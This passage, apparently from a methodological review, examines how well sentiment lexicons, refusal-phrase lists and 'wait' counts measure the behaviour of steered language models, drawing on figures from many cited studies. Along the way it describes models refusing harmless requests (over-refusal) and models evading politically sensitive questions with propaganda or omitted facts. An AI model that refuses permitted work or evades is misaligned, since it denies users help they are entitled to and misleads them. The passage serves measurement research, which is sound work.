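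Boukes also worked on a follow-up, van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes (2021), *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis*, which compared more methods on Dutch economic headlines. It reached three conclusions:

1. Trained coders and paid online crowds still gave the best results.
2. No dictionary came close to acceptable validity.
3. Machine learning, especially deep learning, did much better than dictionaries but worse than people.

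Some of the dictionaries' errors may have come from translation. Öhman (2021) points out in *The Validity of Lexicon-based Emotion Analysis in Interdisciplinary Research* that the team translated the headlines into English to use English dictionaries.

### Book reviews and short posts

Dictionaries did no better on book reviews. For *Examining Sentiment in Complex Texts* (Munnes, Harsch and colleagues, 2022), trained raters scored 6,041 short summaries of German book reviews from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good). Pairs of raters agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86. Scores from three ready-made dictionaries, including a German version of VADER, correlated with the ratings at 0.29 to 0.39, depending on the dictionary and how the researchers prepared the text. At best, the dictionary scores accounted for about 15% of the variation in the ratings.

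Book reviews are hard to score because they mix the reviewer's opinion with the plot, so a glowing review of a gloomy novel can contain many negative words. Names can also cause false matches. For example, the surname of the writer Freya Stark is also the German word for "strong".

The researchers also made their own dictionaries by starting with a few positive and negative words and adding words that appear in similar contexts. These did worse, with correlations of −0.01 to 0.28. One problem was that including "regret" led them to add "astonishment".

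The best method was wordscores, which learns a value for every word from texts that people have already rated. When trained on half of the rated reviews, it produced scores that correlated with the ratings of the other half at 0.58 to 0.61. Wordscores ignores word order, as a simple dictionary does. Much of the dictionaries' weaker agreement with the ratings therefore came from having the wrong words and weights for this kind of text, not only from ignoring context.

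*A systematic evaluation of text mining methods for short texts* (Macanovic and Przepiorka, 2024) compared methods on four sets of online posts that averaged 13 to 15 words. It measured agreement with human labels by the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect match. The invented refusal list, with 75% precision and 72% recall, would have an F-score of 0.73.

| Method | Motives in market feedback | Morals in election tweets | Emotions on Reddit | Hate speech in tweets |
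|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made dictionary | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Dictionary built from labeled posts | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Model trained on labeled posts | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with brief instructions | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The dictionaries used a yes/no match, as most refusal lists do. They found many true cases but also produced many false positives. The hate speech figures are weaker than they look because one label was much more common than the others. Each tweet had one of three labels, and about 77% had the same one, so always guessing that label would score 0.77, which is higher than the ready-made dictionary scored.

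A ready-made dictionary compared best with the other methods on the election tweets. Its makers had designed it for the same moral categories the coders used, and other researchers had validated it extensively. The emotion dictionary that did worst on Reddit included "whimsical" but lacked "cool" and "awesome".

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. For some categories, agreement between coders was as low as 0.18 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, so the last row of the table is weak evidence about today's LLM judges.

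### The case for averaging

Öhman argues that comparing lexicon scores with readers' labels sentence by sentence can make a useful lexicon look bad. A lexicon gives a sentence with two sad words twice the score of a sentence with one, while a reader would probably mark both as sad. Öhman argues that lexicons work well on larger units of text, such as a whole speech or novel, and that researchers should judge them by how useful they are for that purpose.

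Öhman's main example is a study of nearly 1,000 Finnish party manifestos, which averaged around 20,000 tokens. Populist parties used about as many emotion words as other parties, but the populists' words were significantly more intense. To check the lexicon, three people read three manifestos and marked which emotions each sentence expressed. The mix of emotions they found was nearly identical to the lexicon's. However, they didn't rate how intense the emotions were, so the check supports the lexicon's mix of emotions more than it supports the finding about intensity.

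Boukes and colleagues tested more broadly by also averaging the scores for each day and week. The table gives the correlations with the coders' ratings for full articles.

| Method | Single articles | Daily averages | Weekly averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 65-word list | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Polyglot | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| SentiStrength | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Pattern | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
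| DANEW | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.15 |

Averaging helped LIWC and the 65-word list but not Pattern or DANEW. The weekly figures are rough because they cover only 22 weeks. The 95% confidence interval for LIWC's correlation of 0.59 runs from about 0.22 to 0.81, and DANEW's negative correlation could easily be due to chance.

Averaging raises a correlation only when the texts in a group share something real, such as a week of bad economic news. If articles from the same week were no more alike in tone than articles from different weeks, averaging would shrink the real differences as fast as the errors, and the correlation would stay about the same. This helps steering researchers because they add the same vector to every response in the steered condition. If the vector makes the model a little angrier each time, an average over 1,000 responses could show the effect even if the score for any one response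 is nearly useless.

### The errors that averaging leaves behind

The trouble is that texts in a group can share errors too. Let $T_i$ be the tone that careful readers would give text $i$, and $X_i$ the lexicon's score on the same scale. We can split the lexicon's error into two parts:

$$X_i = T_i + b_g + u_i$$

Here $b_g$ is the average error in group $g$, and $u_i$ is whatever error remains for that one text. Suppose the $u_i$ are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ texts in each condition and subtracting unsteered (0) from steered (1) gives

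$$\bar X_1 - \bar X_0 = (\bar T_1 - \bar T_0) + (b_1 - b_0) + (\bar u_1 - \bar u_0)$$

The last term has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, which shrinks as the researcher collects more text. The term $b_1 - b_0$ doesn't depend on $n$. It corresponds to the recall and false-alarm terms in the earlier equation for yes/no scores.

Suppose readers rating tone on a seven-point scale would find no difference, but steering makes the model use "kind" more often in the sense of "type", which raises the average positive score by 0.2. If the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma$, is 1.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.42 with 25 responses in each condition, and the researcher will probably find nothing. With 2,500 in each, the standard error is 0.042 and the difference is nearly five standard errors, so the larger sample makes the researcher more likely to conclude, wrongly, that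 steering changed the tone.

The same thing happened in the county study, where LIWC's positive-emotion score had the wrong sign even with over a billion tweets.

Öhman avoids much of this problem by asking researchers to claim only that they are analyzing "the distribution of emotion-laden words", and calls any stronger claim "misguided at best and disingenuous at worst". A steering researcher following this advice can report that a vector made angry words more common. To report that the vector made the model angrier, they would need to show that $b_1 - b_0$ is small.

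Öhman also objects that labeling 100 long documents is impractical, since even 3,000-word chunks would total 300,000 words. This is a fair point about manifestos, but 100 chatbot responses of 300 words each total only 30,000 words, which a few people could read in a day or two.

### Does more text help?

We might expect scores to be more accurate for longer texts, which have more words to average over. In *Evaluating the Validity of Simplified Chinese Version of LIWC*, Zhao, Jiao and colleagues (2016) tested the tool on a month of posts from each of 60 users of Weibo (a Chinese site similar to Twitter), 60 personal blog posts and 60 news commentaries. Three raters judged how strongly each text, or each user's month of posts, expressed 18 categories. The table gives the correlations between their ratings and the share of matching words for four of these categories.

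| Category | Month of Weibo posts | Blog posts | News commentaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Negative emotion | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Money | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Death | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

LIWC was good at detecting that a blog post or commentary was about money or death, but mediocre at detecting emotion in every type of text. The correlations for money and death were much lower on Weibo, probably in part because each user's text consisted of about 99 separate posts on different subjects. Length can't explain the difference, since a user's posts for the month averaged about 2,500 characters, compared with about 1,600 for a blog post or commentary. Slang may also have lowered the correlation for death, because the raters ignored posts that used the word only for emphasis (as in the English "bored to death").

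For single Weibo posts, LIWC caught most of the expressions that the raters identified but also flagged many posts that didn't contain them. Zhao and colleagues still suggest that counting the posts with at least one match may work better than the usual measure, the share of words that match. This makes sense if false matches are about equally common in every user's posts.

These results suggest that a word list is more likely to detect steering toward a topic than steering toward an emotion. They also suggest that pooling many short responses to different prompts isn't the same as having one long response.

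### From human writing to model writing

People wrote the texts in all of these studies. A language model may use the same words differently, so a lexicon that works on human writing could fail on model output.

Two related studies come close to testing this. For the first, *Secret Keepers* (2024), Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues collected speeches from the US Congress, student essays, Facebook posts and reactions to news articles, along with independent information about the writers, including questionnaire answers about personality, empathy and moral values. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini to rephrase each text or correct its grammar, then checked whether LIWC categories and other word lists still correlated with the writers' traits.

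The rewriting mostly preserved the meaning but changed many words. For example, one student wrote "I feel a little relieved and tired", which a model changed to "Personally, I feel a mixture of relief and fatigue". A word list that contains "tired" but not "fatigue" would match only the original.

Some links between words and traits held with every model and both prompts. For instance, neurotic authors still used more negative-emotion words. Other links disappeared, such as the one between openness and long words. A few appeared only after rewriting, including one between loyalty and words about helping others.

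Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, repeated the test with a newer Llama model and more prompts, and reported more of the correlations. Some of the links they describe as weakened hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and the one between loyalty and words about friends from 0.075 to 0.060. The paper lists both as no longer significant, with the same confidence interval of −0.005 to 0.115. That interval is too wide for samples of over 2,300 and 3,600 texts. The standard formula gives about 0.01 to 0.10 for extraversion and 0.03 to 0.09 for loyalty, so neither link clearly vanished.

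The link between gender and negative-emotion words is a better example of a loss, since the difference between men and women fell from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations after rewriting. Even the links that remained were weak. Neuroticism correlated with negative-emotion words at 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after, so it explained only about 4% of the variation in their use both times.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the writers' traits from the original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. The average F-score fell from 0.658 to 0.602 for personality and from 0.694 to 0.623 for gender. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from random guessing. The classifiers were trained only on human writing, so the lower scores don't prove that the information was gone. A classifier trained on rewritten text might recover some of it.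 Steering researchers face the same problem when they score a model's output with a lexicon or classifier made for human text.

The errors were also systematic. After rewriting, the classifiers misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often than the reverse, and they tended to make authors seem older and less empathetic. Someone who compared the average predictions for the original and rewritten texts could therefore conclude that the two groups of authors had different politics, even though they were the same people. Averaging over more texts wouldn't fix this.

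The 2024 study found that combining all of an author's essays made the empathy classifiers less likely to lose accuracy. This somewhat supports Öhman's argument, but the combined data had only 57 authors, so the accuracy figures are noisy and a real loss may have been harder to detect.

### What a steering researcher can borrow

Rewriting a person's essay differs from steering because the rewriting models started from human text and were told to keep its content, while a steered model writes its own answer. The two studies also tested whether words reveal an author's traits, not whether readers would find the text angry or cheerful. None of these studies measured how much a steering vector itself changes the dictionary's errors, which is what matters in a steering experiment.

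Comparisons with human ratings and surveys give researchers good reason to expect errors from dictionaries, which often did badly even on the kinds of human text that people commonly use them for. The size of the error depended on the category, the type of text, whether researchers scored single texts or averages, and what they asked the human readers. Even within one dictionary, LIWC, correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.05 for one category of thinking words in Chinese blogs to 0.85 for leisure words in Chinese news commentaries.

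Borrowing error rates can therefore give a badly wrong answer. Suppose LIWC labels 12% of a model's steered responses as negative. On the Dutch headlines, it had a recall of 19% and, judging from the published counts, a false-positive rate of about 5.7%. Solving the earlier equation $m = rp + f(1-p)$ for the true share of negative responses gives

$$p = \frac{m-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.12 - 0.057}{0.19 - 0.057} \approx 0.47$$

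If LIWC's recall on this model's responses is actually 60% and its false-positive rate is 10%, the right answer is 0.02/0.50, or 4%. The 60% and 10% are hypothetical, and finding the real rates would require labeling the model's own responses. Öhman reports that van Atteveldt and colleagues recommend labeling at least 100 texts, and ideally 300, to validate a dictionary. For a steering experiment, that would mean labeling 100 to 300 steered responses and as many unsteered ones.

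## Refusal phrases tested on steered models

Researchers have scored some steered models' responses with both a list of refusal phrases and a separate judge. One list missed about 30% of the refusals. Another missed over 40%, and it missed nearly all of them at the highest steering strengths.

### What a phrase list misses and wrongly flags

Some tests count a response as a refusal if a listed phrase appears anywhere in it. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts only responses that start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This avoids flagging an apology in the middle of an answer, but it misses a refusal that follows two sentences of polite chat.

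A model can refuse without using a stock phrase. It might object that a request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype", change the subject, or offer something safer than what the user asked for. One extra word can also prevent a match. The list in *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) includes "It is not recommended to". In an example from *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a program. The model replies that it is "generally not recommended" and suggests restarting the computer if all else fails. This reply doesn't match the *SCANS* phrase because it includes the word "generally".

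The SCANS list also includes "Sorry" and "I don't", so it would flag helpful answers such as "Sorry to hear your laptop froze. Hold the power button for ten seconds."

The Python reply is hard for people to label too, because it gives advice but not the advice the user wanted. Researchers who use LLM judges have settled such cases in different ways:

- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and an on-topic answer without the usable details as a refusal.
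- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts the offer of a safe alternative as a refusal.
- *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal.

A list's recall therefore depends partly on which of these rules the judge follows.

### 160 responses at eight strengths

The test in *Look Before You Steer* is especially useful because it covers a range of steering strengths. The researchers steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate directions. They wanted to predict how strongly they had to push each feature to make the model refuse more often, and they measured refusals with a phrase list. They checked the list against an independent judge on 160 responses, with 10 refusals and 10 non-refusals at each of eight strengths from 0 to 20.

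| | List flags it | List does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, according to the judge | 46 | 34 | 80 |
| Not a refusal | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 47 | 113 | 160 |

The list flagged 47 responses, and 46 of them (97.9%) were refusals, but it found only 57.5% of all the refusals. Its labels matched the judge's on 78.1% of the responses.

Agreement fell to 60% at α = 10 and 50% at α = 20. On a balanced sample, a program that never flags anything would also score 50%. The researchers don't report recall at each strength, but we can nearly work it out from these figures. If the one false positive came from a lower strength, the list got all ten non-refusals right at both α = 10 and α = 20, so the rest of its correct labels were refusals:

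| Steering strength | Refusals | Found by the list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 (six strengths) | 60 | 44 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

If the false positive came from one of the two highest strengths instead, some of these counts would change by one.

The phrase list clearly fails measurement invariance. By design, half the responses in the sample are refusals at every steering strength, but counting matches to the list gives a refusal rate of about 37% up to α = 5, 10% at α = 10 and zero at α = 20. Someone who plotted only the match rates would conclude that strong steering had stopped the model from refusing.

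However, some of the missed responses at high strengths may not have been refusals. The researchers attribute the drop in agreement to repetitive, degenerate text that contained no refusal phrases, but the judge still labeled half of the sampled responses at α = 20 as refusals. A model that repeats one word until it runs out of space hasn't answered the request, but most readers wouldn't call that refusing. Some of the errors counted against the phrase list in the table may therefore be the judge's. A separate label for unusable text, like the one in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, would avoid this problem.

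The precision of 97.9% also depends on the balanced sample. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and true refusal rate $p$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Here $r$ = 0.575 and $f$ = 1/80 = 0.0125. If the model refuses 10% of requests, precision is 0.0575/0.06875, or about 84%. If it refuses 2%, precision falls to about 48%. This drop matters for steering that is meant to make refusals rare.

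Even these figures are uncertain, because the false-positive rate is based on a single error in 80 responses. Its 95% confidence interval extends to about 6.8%. At that rate, precision would be only 49% for a model that refuses 10% of requests.

### Does the error make the results conservative?

The researchers define a feature's required strength as the lowest tested α that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. They found that features whose directions are close to those of many other features tend to require less strength, with correlations as strong as −0.546. Since the list of refusal phrases undercounts refusals, they argue the true strengths are probably lower than reported and the true correlations probably stronger.

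The argument about strengths holds if the error rates are constant. By the earlier equation for the flagged share, each one-point rise in the true rate then raises the count by only $r - f$, or 0.5625 points. A feature has to raise the true rate by 17.8 points before the count rises by 10, so the reported strength tends to be too high.

The undercount doesn't necessarily make the correlations too weak. A constant undercount has the same effect as a stricter threshold, and the researchers found that their correlations were stable at thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. A true rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of 5.6 points in the count, close to the lowest threshold tested. Random labeling errors add noise, which usually weakens a correlation, but the threshold test gives no sign of a large effect.

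The error rates aren't constant, though, so the estimate of the required strength can be too high or too low. Suppose a feature has no effect until α = 10, where it raises the true refusal rate from 40% to 60%. With the recall figures in the table, the count falls from about 30% to 12.5%, so the feature appears not to work at that strength. This error fits the researchers' argument, because it makes the strength they record too high.

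Suppose the model refuses half of all requests with and without steering, but steering makes it use more stock phrases, so the phrase list's recall rises from 60% to 80%. The measured refusal rate then rises from 30% to 40%, and the feature passes the threshold without causing any more refusals. The check can't rule this out because it includes only ten refusals at each strength. If the list found seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 35% to 93%.

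Before calculating the refusal rate, the researchers also remove responses that have fewer than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row or are extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of responses. The filter should remove some of the text behind the poor agreement at high strengths, but it can also raise the refusal rate when the model refuses no additional requests. Suppose the model refuses 40 of 100 requests, and steering garbles 24 of the other 60 responses. If the filter removes those 24, the refusal rate rises from 40% to 53%, even if the phrase list identifies every refusal correctly.

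Errors like these could also inflate the correlations. Neighbors of the easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as neighbors of the hard-to-steer features. If features with such neighbors produce more refusals of the "I cannot" kind, the list will detect their effects sooner, and part of the correlation will come from how the refusals are worded.

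Of the 88 features that reached the threshold at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, 87 did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The list still found about three-quarters of refusals in that range, so its much poorer detection at high strengths probably had little effect on this result. That problem may matter more for Llama 3.1, where the average required strength was 6.71 at one layer. The reported strengths may well be too high, but the check gives little reason to think that the true correlations are stronger.

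### A larger comparison on harmless requests

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring 28,400 responses that steered Llama and Tülu models gave to harmless requests. The first checked for patterns of explicit refusal, such as an apology or "I must decline". The second used Gemma 2 27B as an LLM judge to label each response as a refusal, compliance, off-topic or gibberish.

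The two agreed on 85.2% of the responses. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70. The judge counted 46.3% of the responses as refusals and the patterns only 34.4%. These percentages are enough to work out where they disagreed:

| | Patterns: refusal | Patterns: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: refusal | 32.95% | 13.35% | 46.3% |
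| Judge: not a refusal | 1.45% | 52.25% | 53.7% |
| Total | 34.4% | 65.6% | 100% |

In about 90% of the disagreements, only the judge labeled the response a refusal. If the judge was always right, the patterns matched 71% of the refusals and 2.7% of the other responses.

But some of the 12-point gap could be the judge's error. Its instructions define a refusal as a response that "declines, deflects, moralizes, or otherwise refuses", which covers much more than an explicit apology. Judge models also tend to label too many responses as refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 12 of the 13 disagreements between judge models and human readers were responses that the models had wrongly labeled as refusals.

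The 28,400 responses also come from only a few hundred prompts, which Bodin and colleagues ran at many steering strengths. They report agreement for each of the two models (κ was 0.68 and 0.70) but not for each strength. The comparison is good evidence that the patterns undercount refusals relative to this judge, but it doesn't show whether the undercount grows with steering.

Phrase lists also miss many refusals from unsteered models. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 responses from 32 models. Precision was 93.0%, but the list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. The list's recall was 56.4%, almost the same as the 57.5% in *Look Before You Steer*.

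Lists can also overcount refusals. The patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) include ethics disclaimers and warnings about misuse, which can also appear in a helpful answer. The patterns flagged 50.0% of 200 responses, more than the human readers did.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with the judgment of three of its researchers, who labeled responses to XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Phrase matching agreed with the researchers' consensus on 90.0% of the responses, while WildGuard, a classifier that can detect refusals, agreed on 96.3%. These figures exclude the responses on which the researchers disagreed, which are probably the hardest to label.

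| Check | Responses | Agreement | Main error of the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Look Before You Steer* | 160, at eight strengths | 78.1% | Missed 34 of 80 refusals |
| Bodin and colleagues | 28,400, steered | 85.2% | Missed about 29% of the judge's refusals |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200, from 32 models | 77.5% | Missed 41 of 94 refusals |
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | 200 | 80.0% | Counted too many refusals |
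| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | XSTest, where readers agreed | 90.0% | Not broken down |

The size and even the direction of the error in the table change from one setting to another. These checks used different lists, models, requests and definitions of refusal, so the table can't show which list is best.

### The case for phrase matching

Phrase matching has also done well in some tests. Cao and colleagues, who developed SCANS to make models refuse fewer harmless requests, hired three people outside the project to judge refusals by Llama 2 and Vicuna. The models were tested on XSTest and on OKTest, a set of 300 harmless questions that contain alarming words. Phrase matching gave refusal rates close to those from the human raters.

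Their results also show that a broad list doesn't always produce many false positives. On OKTest, the list flagged only 0.33% of the steered Llama 2 model's responses, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much higher. A low count doesn't show whether the list missed refusals, but the human check makes it unlikely that it missed many.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that phrase matching caught most refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. On harmful requests, they saw a small gap between matching and human labels, so they used WildGuard to score safety in their main experiments. Matching and WildGuard showed similar general trends in their early tests.

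Word matching may also work well when a task has a narrow vocabulary. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) used words such as "undefined" and "no solution" to detect when a model declined an unanswerable question. A review of 4,500 records found only four false positives. However, none of the review's three labels covered missed refusals, and the researchers have since replaced the word list with a classifier.

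Unlike a phrase list, an LLM judge might also refuse to rate a harmful exchange. If a researcher drops those cases, the remaining sample contains fewer of the responses that matter most. Bodin and colleagues rule this out by comparing the probabilities the judge gives to the letters A, B, C and D and taking the highest, so the judge doesn't generate any text.

Cao and colleagues also suggest that steered models may refuse in more formulaic wording, which a list of phrases can easily cover. Matching would then be more accurate on steered text, but it would also catch a larger share of refusals, raising the count even if the model refused no more often.

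The ten tokens that best matched the SCANS steering direction in the middle layers of Llama 2 included "cannot", "reject" and "impossible". Steering a model toward refusal could therefore also make it more likely to use the words on the list. If steering away from refusal made the model avoid "cannot" even when it still declined a request, the count would exaggerate the fall in refusals. The human raters' agreement with the counts suggests that this wasn't a large problem for SCANS, but it doesn't show whether it would be for other vectors or models.

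### Refusing is different from being harmless

In September 2026, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* defended phrase matching for measuring over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). It considered Llama Guard 3, a classifier that detects harmful content, as the alternative. If a model refuses to tell a user where to buy a can of Coke, the response is useless but safe, and a harm classifier isn't designed to flag safe responses.

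The researchers ran both methods on XSTest responses from four versions of Gemma 2 9B:

| Version of the model | Phrase matching | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Trained to imitate safe answers | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on safe answers with reasoning | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Trained to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones | 31.6% | 0.8% |

The table is good evidence that a harm classifier is the wrong tool for measuring over-refusal, but it doesn't show that phrase matching is accurate, because the fair comparison would be with a judge or classifier trained to detect refusals. The researchers rely on the human check in SCANS as evidence of accuracy, but that check covered Llama 2 and Vicuna, and they trained newer models. They also point out that matching is unreliable for the version without safety training, since that model may not have learned the usual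 refusal phrases.

In their steering experiments, one Llama model steered at a high strength wrote only "I I I I". The researchers warn that phrase matching may count such collapsed text as a refusal. In *Look Before You Steer*, the phrase list counted collapsed text as not refusing. Collapsed text can therefore raise or lower a refusal count, depending on whether the model repeats a listed phrase.

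Bodin and colleagues compared their judge's compliance labels with the harm labels from a classifier in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, on 45,200 responses to harmful requests. The two agreed on 94.9% of responses. Most of this agreement comes from responses that neither flagged, since the judge labeled only 10.0% compliant and the classifier labeled only 11.5% harmful.

These figures imply that about 8.2% of the responses were both compliant and harmful. Nearly one in five of the responses that the judge labeled compliant were therefore harmless according to the classifier, perhaps because the model tried to help but gave useless information. More than a quarter of the responses that the classifier labeled harmful were not compliant according to the judge. Some of these mismatches are surely labeling errors, but the two outcomes can also differ when both labels are right. A fall in refusals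 on harmful requests therefore doesn't directly measure how much more harmful the model has become.

### Models that decline without refusing

The strongest objection to phrase lists is that a model can avoid a question without appearing to refuse. In *Refusal Steering* (December 2025), García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus argued that predefined patterns don't work for state-of-the-art models. They studied Chinese models on politically sensitive topics, where a response may repeat the government's position, argue for a different account of events, change the subject or leave out key facts. A list of apologies can't detect this kind of response, such as one from Qwen3-Next stating that public discourse in China "remains vibrant".

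They replaced the patterns with an LLM judge. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from the model, and the judge marked each one +1 for a refusal or −1 for anything else. They averaged the marks, giving more weight to answers the model was more likely to produce. The average runs from −1, when the model never refuses, to +1, when it always does.

This dispute is partly about what counts as a refusal. Some readers would call the Qwen3-Next response propaganda or evasion, and a judge that labels it a refusal is measuring something broader than a phrase list does. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) first labels whether a response complies, then records explicit non-compliance as one of several features. Under this scheme, a phrase list mainly measures explicit non-compliance.

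Indirect wording also explains most of the refusals missed in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, so the objection isn't limited to politics. But the 90.0% agreement on XSTest shows that matching can work reasonably well on some kinds of requests. A researcher who reports that steering reduced "explicit refusals" needs much less evidence than one who reports that the model became more willing to answer.

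## Reasoning markers, sentiment and emotion scores tested on steered text

"Wait" is harder to interpret than "I cannot" because a model may write it after detecting a mistake or before continuing with the same plan. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* steered a model to backtrack (drop one line of thought and try another) and compared its count of "wait" with other evidence of backtracking.

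The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to write out its reasoning. GPT-4o labeled the sentences in which the model backtracked. To get the steering vector, the researchers averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before those sentences and subtracted the overall average. Adding the vector at layer 10 raised the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which the researchers used as their score.

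Counting words produces both kinds of error on an unsteered response about an ant on a cube. "Hmm, let's try to visualize this" is counted, although the model isn't dropping an approach there. The count later misses "Alternatively, maybe it's easier to think about the cube's net", where the model changes its approach without using either of the counted words.

### "Wait" against a judge and against readers

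The researchers compared the sentences containing "wait" with those GPT-4o labeled as backtracking, using 300 questions about logic, geometry and probability. The last column below is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of sentences containing "wait" for each sentence labeled as backtracking.

| Steering strength | Precision | Recall | Flags per backtracking sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
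| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 1.07 |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% | 1.41 |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% | 1.32 |

If GPT-4o's judgments are correct, the misses and false alarms almost cancel without steering, but at strength 12 the word flags 32% too many sentences. If the count tripled between strengths 0 and 12, backtracking would have become only about 2.3 times as common.

Precision fell, although it should rise if steering makes backtracking more common and the error rates stay the same. So by GPT-4o's labels, the word's false-positive rate went up, and the word fails measurement invariance.

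GPT-4o's labels may be the problem, though. When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they judged about 83% of the keyword hits to be real backtracking. GPT-4o had sometimes labeled such sentences as something else, such as "uncertainty-estimation". The word therefore looks much more reliable than GPT-4o's labels suggested, but the researchers give one figure for all steering strengths, so we can't tell whether steering made the word less reliable or made GPT-4o miss more backtracking. Reading 100 hits from each strength would help to settle this. The 83% also doesn't account for backtracking in sentences without the word.

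Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, give another reason not to treat the judge's labels as ground truth. They studied how training changes a model's use of "wait" and found that an LLM judge's labels can show the opposite trend in revisions from human labels.

The keyword set also varies within the steering paper. The main score uses "wait" and "hmm", a later test of the vector uses "wait" and "but", and the comparison with GPT-4o uses only "wait". The table therefore doesn't validate "hmm".

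The broader list of backtracking markers in *The Value Axis*, which includes "Actually" and "No,", flagged 1,584 of 4,550 responses to competition math problems. Of the flagged responses, 83% were longer than 2,000 tokens, compared with 45% of the others. Backtracking makes a response longer, but a long response also has more chances to contain a word like "Actually".

### Random noise and the output vocabulary

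The backtracking vector raised the number of times a reasoning model wrote "wait" far more than any of the other changes tested on its activations. To check whether any disturbance would have the same effect, the tests included random noise, the model's average activation, an amplified copy of the current activation, and vectors for other reasoning steps such as deduction.

However, the noise also raised the count, so the count may lack discriminant validity. Noise carries no information about backtracking and may have only made the word more likely, in which case the count rose without any change in behavior. Alternatively, the noise might have caused reasoning errors that the model detected and backtracked to fix, in which case the count was right. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because the noisy responses were coherent and seemed to backtrack more, but they call this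 observation anecdotal. Until someone labels those responses, a fair test should compare a backtracking vector with both noise of the same size and the unsteered baseline.

Their other control tested whether the vector directly promotes the listed words at the output layer. They multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix and averaged the resulting scores over tokens containing "wait" or "but". The vector from the base model (Llama before its reasoning training) had no significant positive score, yet it steered the reasoning model well. Vectors from later layers promoted the words directly but were less effective for steering.

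The average may include too many tokens, since a rule that accepts any token containing "but" also accepts "button" and "distribution". The average could therefore miss a strong push on a few "Wait" tokens, although it did detect a push in the later-layer vectors. The control is good evidence against a direct push on these tokens at layer 10, but the vector could still act through later layers to make the model more likely to write "Wait" without any reconsideration.

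The same vector also did not make the base model write the keywords, so its effect depends on something the reasoning model learned in training. That could be backtracking itself or only the habit of writing "Wait".

### More "wait", worse answers

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, chose features by their effect on a word instead of a behavior. They used a crosscoder, a tool that finds directions in the activations of two related models, to pick 50 features that make "wait" more likely and 50 that make it less likely. They then steered the same DeepSeek model with each feature on one problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100.

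Steering with features that promote "wait" often produced "WaitWait..." and little else, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these features trigger reasoning. Some of the features that suppress "wait" made the model start again from an earlier step, which is close to what most people mean by backtracking. Counting "wait" could therefore rank the two groups in the wrong order by how much they cause backtracking.

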